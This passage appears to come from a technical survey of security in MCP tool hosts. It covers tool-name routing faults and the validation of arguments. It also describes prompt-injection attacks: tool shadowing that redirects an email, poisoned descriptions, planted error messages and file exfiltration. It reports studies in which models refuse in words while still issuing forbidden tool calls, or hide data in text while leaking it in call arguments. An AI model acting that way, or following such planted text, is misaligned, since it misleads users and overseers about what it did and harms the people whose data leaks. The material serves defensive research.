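The larger change came in 2026, when the developers rebuilt the VS Code extension on the Cline SDK. Cline says that each release during the transition contained both the old and new extensions, and that a remotely controlled setting determined which one a user's editor loaded. Two people with the same version could therefore be running different code. The developers extended the new code to all users on 23 August.

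A release that Releasebot first recorded the next day made the new extension's "Use MCP servers" setting enough to approve every MCP tool. Until then, the setting had worked only for tools that the user had also opted in individually, which the developers treated as a bug. Two days later, another release hid the checkboxes for individual tools, which no longer had any effect.

With the old code, a new user would see prompts even if "Use MCP servers" was on, because no individual tool had been opted in. With the new code, the same setting would remove every MCP prompt. The result in the matrix makes sense if the researchers read the new code and the setting is on in a fresh installation.

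Cline's documentation doesn't confirm that last point. *Auto Approve* recommends leaving MCP auto-approval off "until you have a specific reason", but it doesn't give the setting's initial value. *Permission Handling* states that Cline's SDK runs a tool without approval unless the developer sets a policy for it. An agent tracing the code could have followed this SDK default and missed a setting that the extension applies on top of it. The second agent may have checked Cline, but the published matrix doesn't identify the 20 hosts that agent traced, and Cline was not among the seven hosts that Yao and colleagues ran.

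## Checks on which tool is being called

Before a host runs a call, it must match the name in the model's output to a tool on a particular server. The host can match the name to the wrong tool even when the model has chosen the right one. The main evidence comes from *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025), an earlier version of the paper already introduced.

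### How the study worked

Li and Gao installed Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline and connected them to servers they had written. They ran each host with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, except Claude Desktop, which supported only Sonnet 4. They repeated each experiment five times for each of the ten pairs of host and model.

The researchers entered their own OpenAI key in Cursor to tell the host's errors from the model's. OpenAI's logging feature recorded the requests Cursor sent and the outputs the model returned. If the model's logged output names the right tool but Cursor runs a different one, the error is the host's. Later sections discuss the study's findings from the same setup on changed arguments, a refusal notice that did not always stop the call, and how often attacks succeeded.

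Li and Gao claim that these failures are feasible but do not claim to have measured precise rates. With five runs, each run changes a percentage by 20 points, and five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate of about 50%. The small sample matters most where the outcome depends on what the model writes. A routing error in the host's code should recur every time, so five runs are better evidence about it. The hosts and models are 2025 versions, and at least one of the faults has changed since.

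### Two tools with the same name

Suppose a user has connected two email servers, `work` and `home`, and each offers a tool named `sendEmail`. Cursor puts `mcp_` and the server's name in front of each tool name, so the model can tell them apart. The user asks to send an email from the home account, and the model correctly names the tool on `home`.

But when Cursor ran the call, it ignored the prefix and used the first tool named `sendEmail` in its list. The list followed the order of the servers in the user's configuration file. If `work` came first, the email went out through `work`, whichever server the model had chosen. Li and Gao call this tool confusion. They did not find it in the other three hosts.

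A prefix that the host later ignores still keeps tool names distinct. Microsoft's *Tool-space Interference*, a study of nearly 1,500 servers, notes that model providers' interfaces reject a request if two tools in it have the same name. Hosts therefore had to make the names different, and each did so with its own method.

The Model Context Protocol offered little guidance at the time. The June 2025 revision of its tools page has no rule for servers that share a tool name. The November 2025 revision recommends unique names within one server, and only the current revision recommends that hosts distinguish between servers. That recommendation covers how to tell the names apart but not how to route the call afterwards, so a host could add prefixes as advised and still have Cursor's fault.

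Cursor users had found the fault themselves. In *Support for multiple instances of the same MCP*, a mid-2025 thread on Cursor's forum, a user trying to reach several databases worked out that Cursor routed calls by tool name alone. Claude Desktop handled the same setup correctly, which is consistent with the study. The user solved the problem by renaming the tools on the servers, which would have been unnecessary if Cursor had used its own prefix.

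Whether anyone notices that a call reached the wrong tool depends on how similar the two tools are. If their parameters differ, a schema check can stop the call by accident. In *MCP Server Tool Collision*, a call meant for Airtable, a database service, reached a tool from another service, Supabase, and failed validation because Supabase's schema had no `base_id` parameter. *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures* describes a similar case in an early version of Cursor. A user's request for a file in a note-taking program went to GitHub's tool of the same name and failed the schema check because that tool required an owner.

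If the schemas match, the call still runs, but on the wrong server. Schemas normally match when someone connects two copies of the same server, such as one for testing and one for live data. The user in *MCP Tool Routing Ignores Server Name* had connected two accounts at Snowflake, a data company. A query for the account name returned the same answer from both connections, and the logs showed only one server receiving queries. The user in *CRITICAL BUG* was running commands with full administrator rights on several machines, where a command sent to the wrong machine could do great damage.

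An approval step may not catch a call to the wrong tool. The user in *Cursor still calls the wrong MCP tools* reports that the chat named the intended server while the call ran on another. Even someone who reads such a display carefully would approve a different call from the one that runs.

### A functional issue or a security flaw

An attacker could exploit tool confusion without deceiving the model. If the attacker's server offers `sendEmail` and comes first in the list, it receives a call that the model addressed to a legitimate server, including the email's recipient and text.

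The attack works only if the user has installed the malicious server, its tool has the same name as the legitimate one and accepts the same arguments, and the malicious server comes earlier in the configuration file. Shared names are common. Among the 44,499 tools that Li and Gao extracted from public Python servers, the name `add` appears 379 times. But this count does not show how many users have two tools with the same name installed together.

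Cursor's label of "functional issue" is defensible, since the fault can occur without an attacker and the users who complained about it had connected servers they trusted. A malicious server on the user's list could also try tool poisoning, which does not depend on a shared name or a place in the file.

The label understates the harm, however. Tool poisoning works only if the model follows the planted instructions, but tool confusion works even if the model ignores them. It overrides the user's decision about which server may receive which data, which the host has a security duty to protect. In *CRITICAL BUG*, Cursor's support called the fault "a critical issue" with "severe impact". The cause is an ordinary programming error, but Li and Gao are right to treat the result as a security problem in any host where users mix servers they trust to different degrees.

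Other hosts failed closed on shared names, which was inconvenient but safer because the user knew that something was wrong. Zed's release notes for its code editor (2025) list a fix for tools that "would not work" when two servers used the same name. In *Resolving Tools Name Conflicts with Multiple MCP Node in AI Agent*, a user of the workflow platform n8n describes how it stopped with an error and told them to rename the tools. The user had already given the two connections different names in n8n, but that did not help.

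### Whether Cursor fixed it

Cursor fixed the fault for some users. Its support staff told the Snowflake user that a fix was in progress, and users in the same thread later confirmed that version 2.3 sent calls to the right server. One of them tested a build dated 2 January 2026.

The fix was incomplete. In *Cursor MCP client confused by multiple tenants of same system*, a developer of business software reported that a later 2.3 build sent every call to one customer's system. Support replied that 2.3.21 had fixed the bug, but that everyone who confirmed the fix used local servers, while this developer's were remote. Another user could not reproduce the problem and suspected that the model was choosing the wrong name. The developer got the diagnosis from Cursor's assistant, so this report is weaker evidence than the Snowflake logs.

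*Cursor still calls the wrong MCP tools* is a complaint about an even later build, from 16 January. Support replied that version 2.4 should fix the problem, but nobody in the thread confirmed that it did.

By March 2026, at least one user was seeing a different symptom. In *Multiple HTTP MCP servers in one project*, a user of Cursor 2.6.21 had added two remote database servers, and the settings showed both as connected. When the agent called the second, Cursor refused with the message "MCP server does not exist" and listed only the first. Renaming the tools didn't help, so this may be a separate bug, although support linked it to the earlier partial fix. Refusing a call is safer than querying the wrong database, but the user could use only one server at a time.

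### Tools that are no longer there

Li and Gao call the study's other identity failure the context-dangling tool issue. It can occur when a user removes the server that provided a tool and then continues a conversation in which the model used that tool successfully. The host sends the model this history along with a current tool list, which no longer includes the tool. The model may then repeat the old call.

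This can happen in ordinary use. All four hosts save past conversations. When the user reopens Cursor, it restores the previous conversation but makes new connections to the servers now listed in the configuration file.

None of the four hosts checked whether the tool was still on the list. Cline performed worst, with the model naming the removed tool in every run, and Windsurf performed best. Since the list and the history were the same for all four, Li and Gao think the hosts' system prompts probably explain the difference. Their success rate measures how often the model named the removed tool, not how often it took a harmful action.

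Most calls to removed tools are harmless because there is nothing left to run. If the user has removed the server, the host should have no connection to send the call through. If the server is still connected but has withdrawn the tool, the Model Context Protocol treats the call to an unknown tool as a protocol error, as it already did in June 2025. The user sees a failed step, and the model may not recover well. According to the current specification, models are less likely to fix this kind of error than, for example, a date in the wrong format.

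Two less common situations could be worse, although the study reports no case of either. In the first, a host that also ignores server names might instead run a tool with the same name on another server. In the second, the user has switched off a tool in the host, but the tool's server stays connected and isn't told about the change. If the host applied the setting only when building the tool list for the model, a call copied from the history would still run.

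Model Context Protocol's *client best practices* recommends that hosts disconnect servers between conversations instead of partway through one. It gives cost as the reason, since changing the tool list invalidates the copy that the model's provider has cached. The practice would also prevent some calls to tools that are no longer available, but not those made in an old conversation that the user reopens after removing a server.

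### One lookup for both faults

Li and Gao recommend that hosts verify a tool's existence and integrity before running it. The existence check needs only a table that the host builds when it collects the tool definitions. With the two email servers, it would contain these rows:

| Name given to the model | Server | Tool on that server |
|---|---|---|
| `mcp_work_sendEmail` | `work` | `sendEmail` |
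| `mcp_home_sendEmail` | `home` | `sendEmail` |

When the model returns a name, the host looks for that exact name and sends the call to the server in the same row. This prevents tool confusion, because the two tools have separate rows and the host never searches for `sendEmail` alone. If the user removes `home`, its row disappears, so a call copied from the history matches no row. The host can then refuse the call and tell the model that the tool is unavailable. The same applies to a tool that the user has switched off, if the host also deletes its row.

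The host should store which server and tool each name refers to, since it cannot always recover them from the name. The user in *CRITICAL BUG* pointed out that Cursor joined the parts with underscores but also allowed underscores in server names. A server `work` with a tool `mail_send` and a server `work_mail` with a tool `send` would both produce `mcp_work_mail_send`. The user suggested keeping the full names in a dictionary and raising an error if one appeared twice. The client library in Prefect's *multi server* splits the name at the first underscore and sends the call to the one server it identifies, which works as long as no server name contains an underscore.

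The table also has to be up to date. The Model Context Protocol recommends that servers notify subscribed clients when their tools change, and a server can specify how long its tool list remains valid (five minutes in the specification's example). Between updates, the table may still list a withdrawn tool, so the server has to reject the call itself with an "unknown tool" error. If the table is missing tools, the host refuses calls that should run, as happened to the Cursor user with two database servers.

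A lookup confirms that the host is calling the tool the model named, but the model may have named the wrong one. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes a malicious server that copies the name, description and schema of a trusted document scanner. Neither the user nor the model can reliably tell the two entries apart, and if the model picks the copy, the lookup will route the call to the malicious server. A provider can also change what a tool does while keeping its name, which is known as a rug pull.

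Bhatt and colleagues propose that providers sign each tool definition cryptographically and give every change a new version number. The host would verify the signature, which an impostor could not produce, then compare the definition with the one the user approved and ask for approval again if anything had changed. But the host would not check the code that runs on the server. The proposal can include a fingerprint of the tool's programming interface, which would reveal changes to the interface, but a provider could still alter the code undetected by leaving the interface and definition the same.

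## Checks on the arguments, and what partial ones miss

A host that sends every call to the right tool can still pass that tool the wrong values. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email the notes of a meeting to a colleague, Dana, at `dana@work.example`. The model returns this call:

```json
{
  "name": "sendEmail",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "stranger@elsewhere.example",
    "subject": "Meeting notes",
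    "body": "Here are the notes from Tuesday."
  }
}
```

The tool exists and is the one the user wanted. The JSON is well formed, and `to` is a string, as the schema requires. Only someone who knows that the user specified Dana can tell that the call is wrong.

Li and Gao produced calls of this kind through tool shadowing, using the hosts and models from their routing tests. One server offered a legitimate email tool. Another offered a tool for adding numbers whose description contained a false statement about who receives the user's email. When the user asked to send an email, the model read every tool description and replaced the user's recipient with the attacker's address, though the adding tool never ran. The attack succeeded in most settings in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, failing only for GPT-4o in Windsurf. Claude Desktop blocked some of the calls.

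A host has several ways to check the arguments before it forwards such a call. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Who can perform it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | The host or its SDK | What the values mean |
| Schema validation | The host, the model's provider or the server | Any limit that the schema leaves out |
| Rules on values | The host, the user's company or the server | A permitted value in the wrong call |
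| Display to the user | The host, with the user deciding | Anything the user overlooks or doesn't recognise |
| Comparison with the request | The host, often with a second model | Wishes that the user never expressed |

The order is not strict. A company's short list of permitted recipients may protect Dana's notes better than a dialog that nobody reads.

### Valid JSON and valid schemas

A JSON parser catches a missing bracket but accepts any value that follows the grammar. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), a study of agents that operate programs through their screens, describes a web agent that had to type the text of a CAPTCHA. The agent sent a well-formed action that still contained the placeholder for the text, and the program forwarded it when it should have raised an error.

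The same study points to a risk in the adapter, the code between the parser and the tool that fills in defaults and rewrites arguments. If the adapter changes what an argument means, a call that fits the schema can still carry out the wrong operation. A host that validates a call before rewriting it has therefore not checked the final values the tool receives.

MCP's schema for its own messages puts few constraints on a tool's arguments, so developers who use an official MCP SDK may get less checking than they expect. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the part of the schema that covers tool calls, which requires a call to have a string as its name and any arguments to form an object. The stranger's address meets these requirements as well as Dana's would. To check `to` itself, the host or server has to apply `sendEmail`'s separate schema.

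The SDKs also fail to enforce some of the protocol's rules for messages. Sun and colleagues confirmed 13 unenforced rules in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK. For example, the specification requires one number to be from 0 to 1, but the Python SDK accepts 1001. The official conformance tests had found none of these gaps. The gaps affect protocol messages rather than tool arguments, so they would not redirect an email, but they show that a declared rule has no effect unless a program enforces it.

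*Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for refining tool calls, illustrates what thorough schema validation involves. Its validator works in this order:

1. It confirms that the call has every required field and no undeclared ones.
2. It compares each argument's type with the declared type.
3. It applies any limits on numbers, any list of permitted values, and any rules about the length or pattern of a string.
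4. Optionally, a language model checks the arguments against the descriptions in the schema.

The call with the stranger's address would pass all four steps. A pattern can require the `to` argument to look like an email address, and the stranger's address does. The language model in the last step reads a description such as "the recipient's address", which fits any recipient.

Most schemas also contain fewer constraints than they could. They are usually valid, and *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no fatal schema errors in 2,766 tools on 195 servers. But a valid schema can consist of little more than field names and types. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public descriptions of web services, the kind of service that many tools call. Only 15.2% of the parameters had a constraint that a program could check, such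 as a list of permitted values or a numeric range. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one constraint appeared only in prose, where a validator cannot apply it.

Those documents are not MCP schemas, but MCP tools also rely heavily on prose. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) studied 1,856 MCP tools and found that 77.21% of their parameter descriptions stated requirements or limits in words, while only 1.83% gave any security guidance. The figures don't show how many of the written limits also appear in a form that a program can check.

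The difference matters even without an attacker. *SilentProbe* tested live services from 27 vendors with deliberately faulty values. All 111 faulty calls produced an error when the schema contained a checkable constraint, but 44 of 61 failed silently when the constraint appeared only in prose. One search for people at companies with 51 to 200 employees used a hyphen in the range where the service expected a comma. The service ignored the range and returned 160,884 results, as many as a search with no size limit.

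Better schemas can prevent such mistakes with little effort. In one of the study's experiments, twelve language models made 88 attempts, all of which used terms that the service didn't recognise. After the accepted terms were listed in the schema, none of 89 attempts did. A list works well for job titles or currencies, whose permitted values the developer knows in advance. But the developer of `sendEmail` wrote its schema before the user mentioned Dana, so the schema cannot specify the right recipient for this message.

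A valid string can also cause harm in a non-malicious server if the server treats part of it as a command or a database query. The protocol requires servers to validate their inputs, but not all of them do it well. Li and Gao built a scanner for MCP servers and, across four public registries, found 833 servers with exploitable code vulnerabilities. Anyone who can influence the arguments sent to such a server may be able to do more than the tool was meant to allow, and a schema that only requires a string doesn't prevent this.

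### Errors that the model can read

When a server rejects an argument, the model can often correct the call if it is told what was wrong, but until late 2025 it often wasn't told. A server could report the problem as a protocol error, which the client handled without showing it to the model, or as a tool execution error, which reached the model as the tool's result. The specification listed "invalid arguments" under protocol errors and "invalid input data" under tool execution errors, and developers interpreted the difference differently.

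*Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (August 2025) proposed that servers report every failed argument check as a tool execution error. The protocol's revision of 25 November 2025 adopted the change.

The proposal uses the flight-booking example described earlier. The tool's schema can require a date in the form dd/mm/yyyy but not a date in the future, so the server's own code has to check that. When the server returned a protocol error, the model did not receive the reason the booking had failed. According to fredericbarthelet, Cursor typically sent a date in 2024 and repeated the same request three times. With the change, the model receives the reason, along with today's date.

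The proposal lists four benefits: models complete more tasks, users see fewer failures, models use their ability to learn from feedback, and applications make fewer repeated calls. All four concern reliability. The change does little for security, because the server still performs the check and an attacker's server can accept any arguments. Even a legitimate email server would not return an error for the stranger's address, because the address is valid.

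Retrying also depends on the model trying to do what the user asked. If injected text has redirected the model, a helpful error message can show it how to complete the attacker's call. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, the server's refusal named the missing confirmation flag, so the model could add it and call the tool again without asking anyone.

Error messages can carry an attack, because the server writes them and the model reads them. Li and Gao had a malicious tool fail on purpose and report that the call lacked a required parameter. Such error messages misled models more often than malicious tool descriptions did, and users were less likely to notice them because the hosts did not display them. The problem predates the November revision, since servers could already return tool execution errors, but the revision makes acting on them part of normal operation.

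The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients validate tool results before passing them to the model. A server can declare a schema for its structured results, and the client can check the results against it. But an error message is ordinary prose, so schema validation cannot distinguish a genuine explanation from a planted instruction.

### Rules about particular values

A rule can restrict an argument to certain folders, domains or commands. The host's developers or the user's company can write these rules, so they don't have to rely on a schema from a server they may not trust.

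*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends converting values to a standard form before comparing them, so that a rule about a file applies however its path is written. For email, it recommends separating drafts from sent messages, internal recipients from external ones, and recipients the user approved from those the model inferred.

A rule that allows only company addresses would stop the email to the stranger but not one to the wrong colleague. A rule that distinguishes approved recipients from inferred ones could catch both, but the host would need to know where the address came from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that marking `to` as a sensitive parameter isn't enough. The program that applies the policy must also trace how the model arrived at the value.

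Rules in actual hosts can be much narrower. According to Yao and colleagues, the default checks in three hosts miss an ordinary deletion. LobeHub's check depends on the argument values, Cherry Studio's on the tool, and Kilo Code's on the mode the user is working in. If the model calls `delete_note` with the title of a note, LobeHub doesn't ask the user for approval, because the title is neither a blacklisted command nor a path to a credential file. For the same reason, an email to the wrong person would go out without approval.

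Of the three, only LobeHub's check examines arguments, so only it counts as parameter verification. It can prevent serious harm, since a stolen credential file may give an attacker access to many other systems. But a list of dangerous values covers only what its developers anticipated, and they can't list the name of a note or a database in advance.

A host might instead restrict the server that supplied a malicious description. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves, for a formal model of an email agent, that restricting only that server does not stop tool shadowing, because the redirected email goes through the trusted mail server, which keeps its permissions. The model simplifies the attack by treating the malicious email as a separate call, whereas in real attacks it replaces the user's own email. In both versions, the harmful call never uses the restricted server.

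### What the user can see

A person who reads the call before it runs could easily notice that the address isn't Dana's. But in Li and Gao's study, every host except Cline collapsed tool call details by default and showed a short summary written by the model. After a successful shadowing attack, the user saw a confirmation that the email had been sent, with no sign that it had gone to someone else.

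Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, examined how well seven hosts displayed arguments in November 2025. They registered tools with few and many parameters, triggered calls, and took screenshots of the approval dialogs. Only Cline scored "high", meaning it displayed all parameters and values prominently. Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Continue and Gemini CLI scored "partial", because users might have to scroll to find important information. Cursor and Langflow, a visual tool for building AI workflows, scored "low", the grade for hosts that hid or shortened the values or required a lot of scrolling.

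Even Cline's score needs some caution, because Huang and colleagues also write that users of both Cline and Claude Desktop had to scroll sideways to see complete values. This matters most when an attack hides a stolen file in a long argument, since the visible part may look harmless. The user would probably see all of a short value such as an email address. Cline's developers have also rebuilt the extension since these tests, so the score may not describe the current version.

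Showing a value to the user helps only if the user can judge it. Most people would recognise Dana's address, but few would know whether a string of random characters identifies the right shopping basket or computing job.

### Comparing the call with the request

For the email to Dana, a simple program could compare the addresses. The user typed `dana@work.example` but the call contains a different address, so the host could stop the call and ask the user.

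But many requests don't contain the value the call needs. If the user says "send the notes to whoever organised the meeting", the model has to find the address in a calendar. A program that accepted only addresses from the user's message would block the correct recipient. If it also accepted any address that a tool had returned, it would let through one that an attacker had planted in a calendar entry. To tell the correct address from a planted one, the host needs a record of which sources the user trusts for this purpose, or a second model that interprets the request.

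The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, described earlier, is a check of the second kind. Unlike schema validation, it has access to the user's messages, but it still makes errors.

Claude Desktop was the only host that Li and Gao credited with validating parameters, and its validation was inconsistent. It sometimes stopped a shadowing attack with a message that the request appeared to violate the company's usage policy. That wording suggests that it was checking for prohibited content, not whether the recipient matched the one the user had named. A content check would be unlikely to stop the example call, because a polite email with meeting notes doesn't violate such a policy, whoever receives it.

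### Seven hosts and four attacks

Huang and colleagues tested how hosts with different combinations of these checks responded to the same attacks. A companion paper, *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026), reports the same experiments with more background on each host.

The researchers connected each host to a server with poisoned tool descriptions. The four attacks tried to make the model pass sensitive files to a tool through an extra parameter, record the user's tool calls, create a link that hid its destination, or download and run a script. A result counted as safe if the attack was prevented, partial if it ran with warnings or limits, and unsafe if it succeeded undetected.

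| Host | Reading files | Logging calls | Disguised link | Running a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

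Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, seven partial and five unsafe. No host was safe against all four attacks. The researchers ranked Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure, but Cline ran the script and Claude Desktop had a partial result for logging. That result is fairly mild, because Claude Desktop did not start logging by itself, although the model could still use the logging tool if the user asked.

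Five of the seven hosts had no "static validation", and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, had only partial validation. In these papers, the term means scanning tool descriptions for malicious instructions before the model reads them, not checking the arguments of a call. A good scan could prevent tool shadowing by rejecting the poisoned description, but a scan that missed it would not catch the altered recipient.

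The model, rather than the host, prevented many of the attacks. Huang and colleagues attribute the safe results for reading files in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue to refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all four safe results for running a script to the model's refusal to download it. A user who switched to a less cautious model might lose this protection without changing any setting in the host. In Li and Gao's tests, tool shadowing succeeded in Cline with the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, although that was a different attack.

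It is sometimes hard to tell whether the host or the model was responsible. The papers credit Cline with detecting injection patterns because it displayed a warning that began "I need to address an important security concern". The wording sounds more like a model's reply than a filter's message, and the researchers also count Cline's refusal to read the files among the model's refusals.

The differences between hosts also partly reflect the models they used. Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Cline ran it alongside a second model. Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow ran Claude Opus 4, and Cursor used several models under its default setting. Cursor's four unsafe results therefore don't show how much worse its checks were. The host also seems to matter, since Claude Code had a partial result for reading files while Claude Desktop and Continue, which ran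 the same model, were safe. But the papers give a single grade for each combination instead of a success rate, so some of this variation could be chance.

Cursor's result for reading files shows that an approval step achieves little when it hides the arguments. The user approved what looked like only a request to add two numbers, with no warning about the files. The files' contents went to the attacker's tool in a parameter the user had no reason to look for.

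In the script test, Cursor and Cline both refused to download from domains with obviously suspicious names but accepted other addresses. The researchers describe this as basic domain filtering. It may stop a careless attacker, but it depends on how an address looks, which the attacker chooses. A list of approved domains would be stricter, but it would also block legitimate sites that nobody had added.

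Both hosts ran the script when "explicitly instructed" to do so, which suggests that the tester asked for the download. If so, comparing the call with the user's request would not have stopped it, because the two matched. The hosts would have needed a rule about which scripts may run, or a sandbox to limit the damage.

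## Refusals that are shown but do not stop the call

In Li and Gao's tool shadowing tests, Claude Desktop sometimes displayed its usage-policy notice but still let the tool run. This can mislead users, who will usually take a refusal to mean that nothing has happened.

A refusal notice that does not stop the call can do more harm than no notice. If the user saw one while the meeting notes meant for Dana went to a stranger, they would have no reason to warn anyone about the leak. They might also repeat the request and send the stranger a second copy.

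Li and Gao call this inconsistent enforcement, but they don't say how often it happened. With five runs per experiment, it may have been only a few times. Their tool poisoning tests suggest that Claude Desktop seldom stopped an attack. The attacks succeeded in 25 of its 30 runs, so it blocked at most five.

The paper also doesn't show which component produced the notice or why the call went ahead, because it includes a log of the model's output for Cursor but not for Claude Desktop. Li and Gao disclosed their findings to the developers of the affected hosts but don't report a reply from Anthropic. They also don't report a retest on a later version, so their observation is evidence only about the 2025 application.

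### How an application should handle a stopped response

Anthropic's documentation explains what developers building on the company's API should do when a response is refused. Readers can use it as a standard for comparison with the Claude Desktop case, but it doesn't discuss that case or explain why it happened.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three kinds of refusal, which have different consequences for a tool call:

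| Refusal | What the application receives | What this means for a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| A safety classifier stops the response | A successful response with the stop reason "refusal" | The application has to discard any call it has already received |
| The API rejects the input | An error code | No response arrives, so there is no call |
| The model declines in words | Ordinary text | A call in the same response is still valid |

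The stop reason field tells the application why the model stopped generating. Because a classifier's refusal counts as a successful response, an application that looks only for errors will miss it. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* stated that the API supplied no message for the user, so developers had to write their own. The code that displays a notice is therefore separate from the code that handles the call, and a developer could write the notice but forget to handle the call.

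Refusals are harder to handle when applications stream responses, as many do, receiving and displaying each piece as the model generates it. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the stop reason is empty when the stream begins and arrives only in a later event. A refusal can come after part of the output, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat that part as incomplete and discard it.

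The discarded part may include a tool call. An application that runs each call as soon as it arrives could therefore send an email before it receives the classifier's refusal. Anthropic's sample code avoids this by running tools only when the stop reason is "tool_use" and handling "refusal" separately. Neither the documentation nor Li and Gao's paper indicates that Claude Desktop ran calls too early.

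To detect a refusal, developers using Anthropic's agent SDK used to have to turn on partial streaming and search the events themselves. Anthropic now recommends checking the stop reason on the final result.

A newer feature, fallback, makes early execution riskier. When a classifier triggers a refusal, the API can pass the request to a second model, which continues in the same stream. The second model receives the first model's text but not its tool calls, and Anthropic tells developers to drop those calls from the conversation history. If the host has already run one of those calls, such as one that sends an email, the second model has no record of it and might send the email again.

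### Refusing in words while making the call

The stop reason does not help when the model itself writes the refusal. A single response can contain both text and a tool call, as in this invented example in Anthropic's format:

```json
{
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "I can't send these notes to that address."
    },
    {
      "type": "tool_use",
      "name": "sendEmail",
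      "input": {
        "to": "stranger@elsewhere.example",
        "subject": "Meeting notes",
        "body": "Here are the notes from Tuesday."
      }
    }
  ],
  "stop_reason": "tool_use"
}
```

A host that follows Anthropic's guidance will run `sendEmail` when it sees the stop reason "tool_use". It will show the refusal to the user, but the refusal will not stop the call.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often models refuse in their text but still make the tool call. It tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six fields such as medicine, finance and law. The improper requests came from the user, whereas in tool shadowing a third party attacks the user. Most of the requests used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

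The tools returned invented records, and fixed rules determined which calls were forbidden. A run counted as a text refusal if the model's final message declined the request and contained none of the personal data planted in the records. The researchers repeated the requests with three system prompts. One was neutral, one told the model to check that an action was authorized before calling a tool, and one encouraged it to call tools proactively.

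With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs, but it had issued a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). The rate was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other four models.

The safety prompt lowered these rates considerably, to between 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.2 both refused in text and made a forbidden call in 28% of all runs with the tool-encouraging prompt and 7% with the safety prompt. Even with the safety prompt, the six models produced 219 such runs. Nearly half of these were in the legal scenarios, where language about privilege and confidentiality readily led to a text refusal but often didn't prevent the call.

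Claude's rate is low partly because it seldom used tools. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of runs. Each of the six models made a forbidden call in at least 76% of the runs where it called a tool.

### What the 79.3% includes

The study scored only the final message, so the refusals in these runs came after the calls. A model may have fetched the records and then decided not to share them. For a lookup, such a refusal has some value because the person who made the improper request doesn't receive the data. Cartagena and Teixeira respond that the call itself is the violation, because the query reaches the data source as soon as it runs. Their argument is strongest for tools that send, export or delete something, because a later refusal can't undo the effect.

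In some GPT-5.2 runs, the model's text replaced sensitive values with "[REDACTED]", but the arguments of its tool calls contained the real Social Security numbers, dates of birth or credentials. Someone who read only the text would think the model had protected the data.

The rates also include the third of the runs in which rules outside the model blocked forbidden calls and returned a denial. In those runs, the model may have declined in its final message only because its call had failed, but the study would still count this as a text refusal with a forbidden call.

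Blocking seems to matter. The published percentages imply roughly 1,000 such cases across all models and prompts. Of these, 511 came from the two-thirds of runs without blocking, so the remaining third supplied about half. The mismatch therefore occurs even without any denial, but 79.3% may be too high for a host that has no blocking rules.

### Two studies of open-weight models

Two studies from October 2026 tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) provide the cleaner evidence on simultaneous refusals, because nothing in their setup blocked a call. They gave seven models with 3 to 12 billion parameters a single tool that fetched a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests included the address of a relevant page that the researchers had saved in advance.

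The models issued 1,274 calls in response to these requests, and 33.6% of the calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. According to Nawal and colleagues, the refusal came after the call. The share of calls with a refusal ranged from 11.5% to 46.6% across six of the seven models. The seventh, Mistral-7B, never wrote a refusal alongside a call, but it made only 23 calls.

The tool could only read pages, so the calls themselves changed nothing. In the same study, three closed models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) called the tool for a harmful request 21% to 44% of the time. The study did not measure how often they refused in words while doing so.

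In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model that refuses a request in an ordinary chat also avoids the harmful action when it has tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three: one for a chat without tools, one for a model with tools, and one that added pressure or a jailbreak. They tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

In the ordinary version with tools, models made an unsafe call for 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they refused in chat, depending on the model. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate, although it refused 75% of harmful requests in chat. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

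These percentages do not measure how often a model refuses and calls a tool at the same time, because the refusal and the call come from separate runs. The versions with tools also often told the model which tool to use, so some of the difference may come from the wording instead of the tools.

Gupta and colleagues show two cases in which Gemma 3 27B produced a refusal and an unsafe call in the same turn. In one, the model declined to retrieve a patient's record without authorization and asked for the patient's ID, but it also generated a call with an invented ID and a setting that requested protected health information. In the other, the model wrote that it had only simulated a call and would not execute it, but it had generated a real call for a privileged legal file. The researchers recorded the calls without running them, but a host that ran every call would have requested both files.

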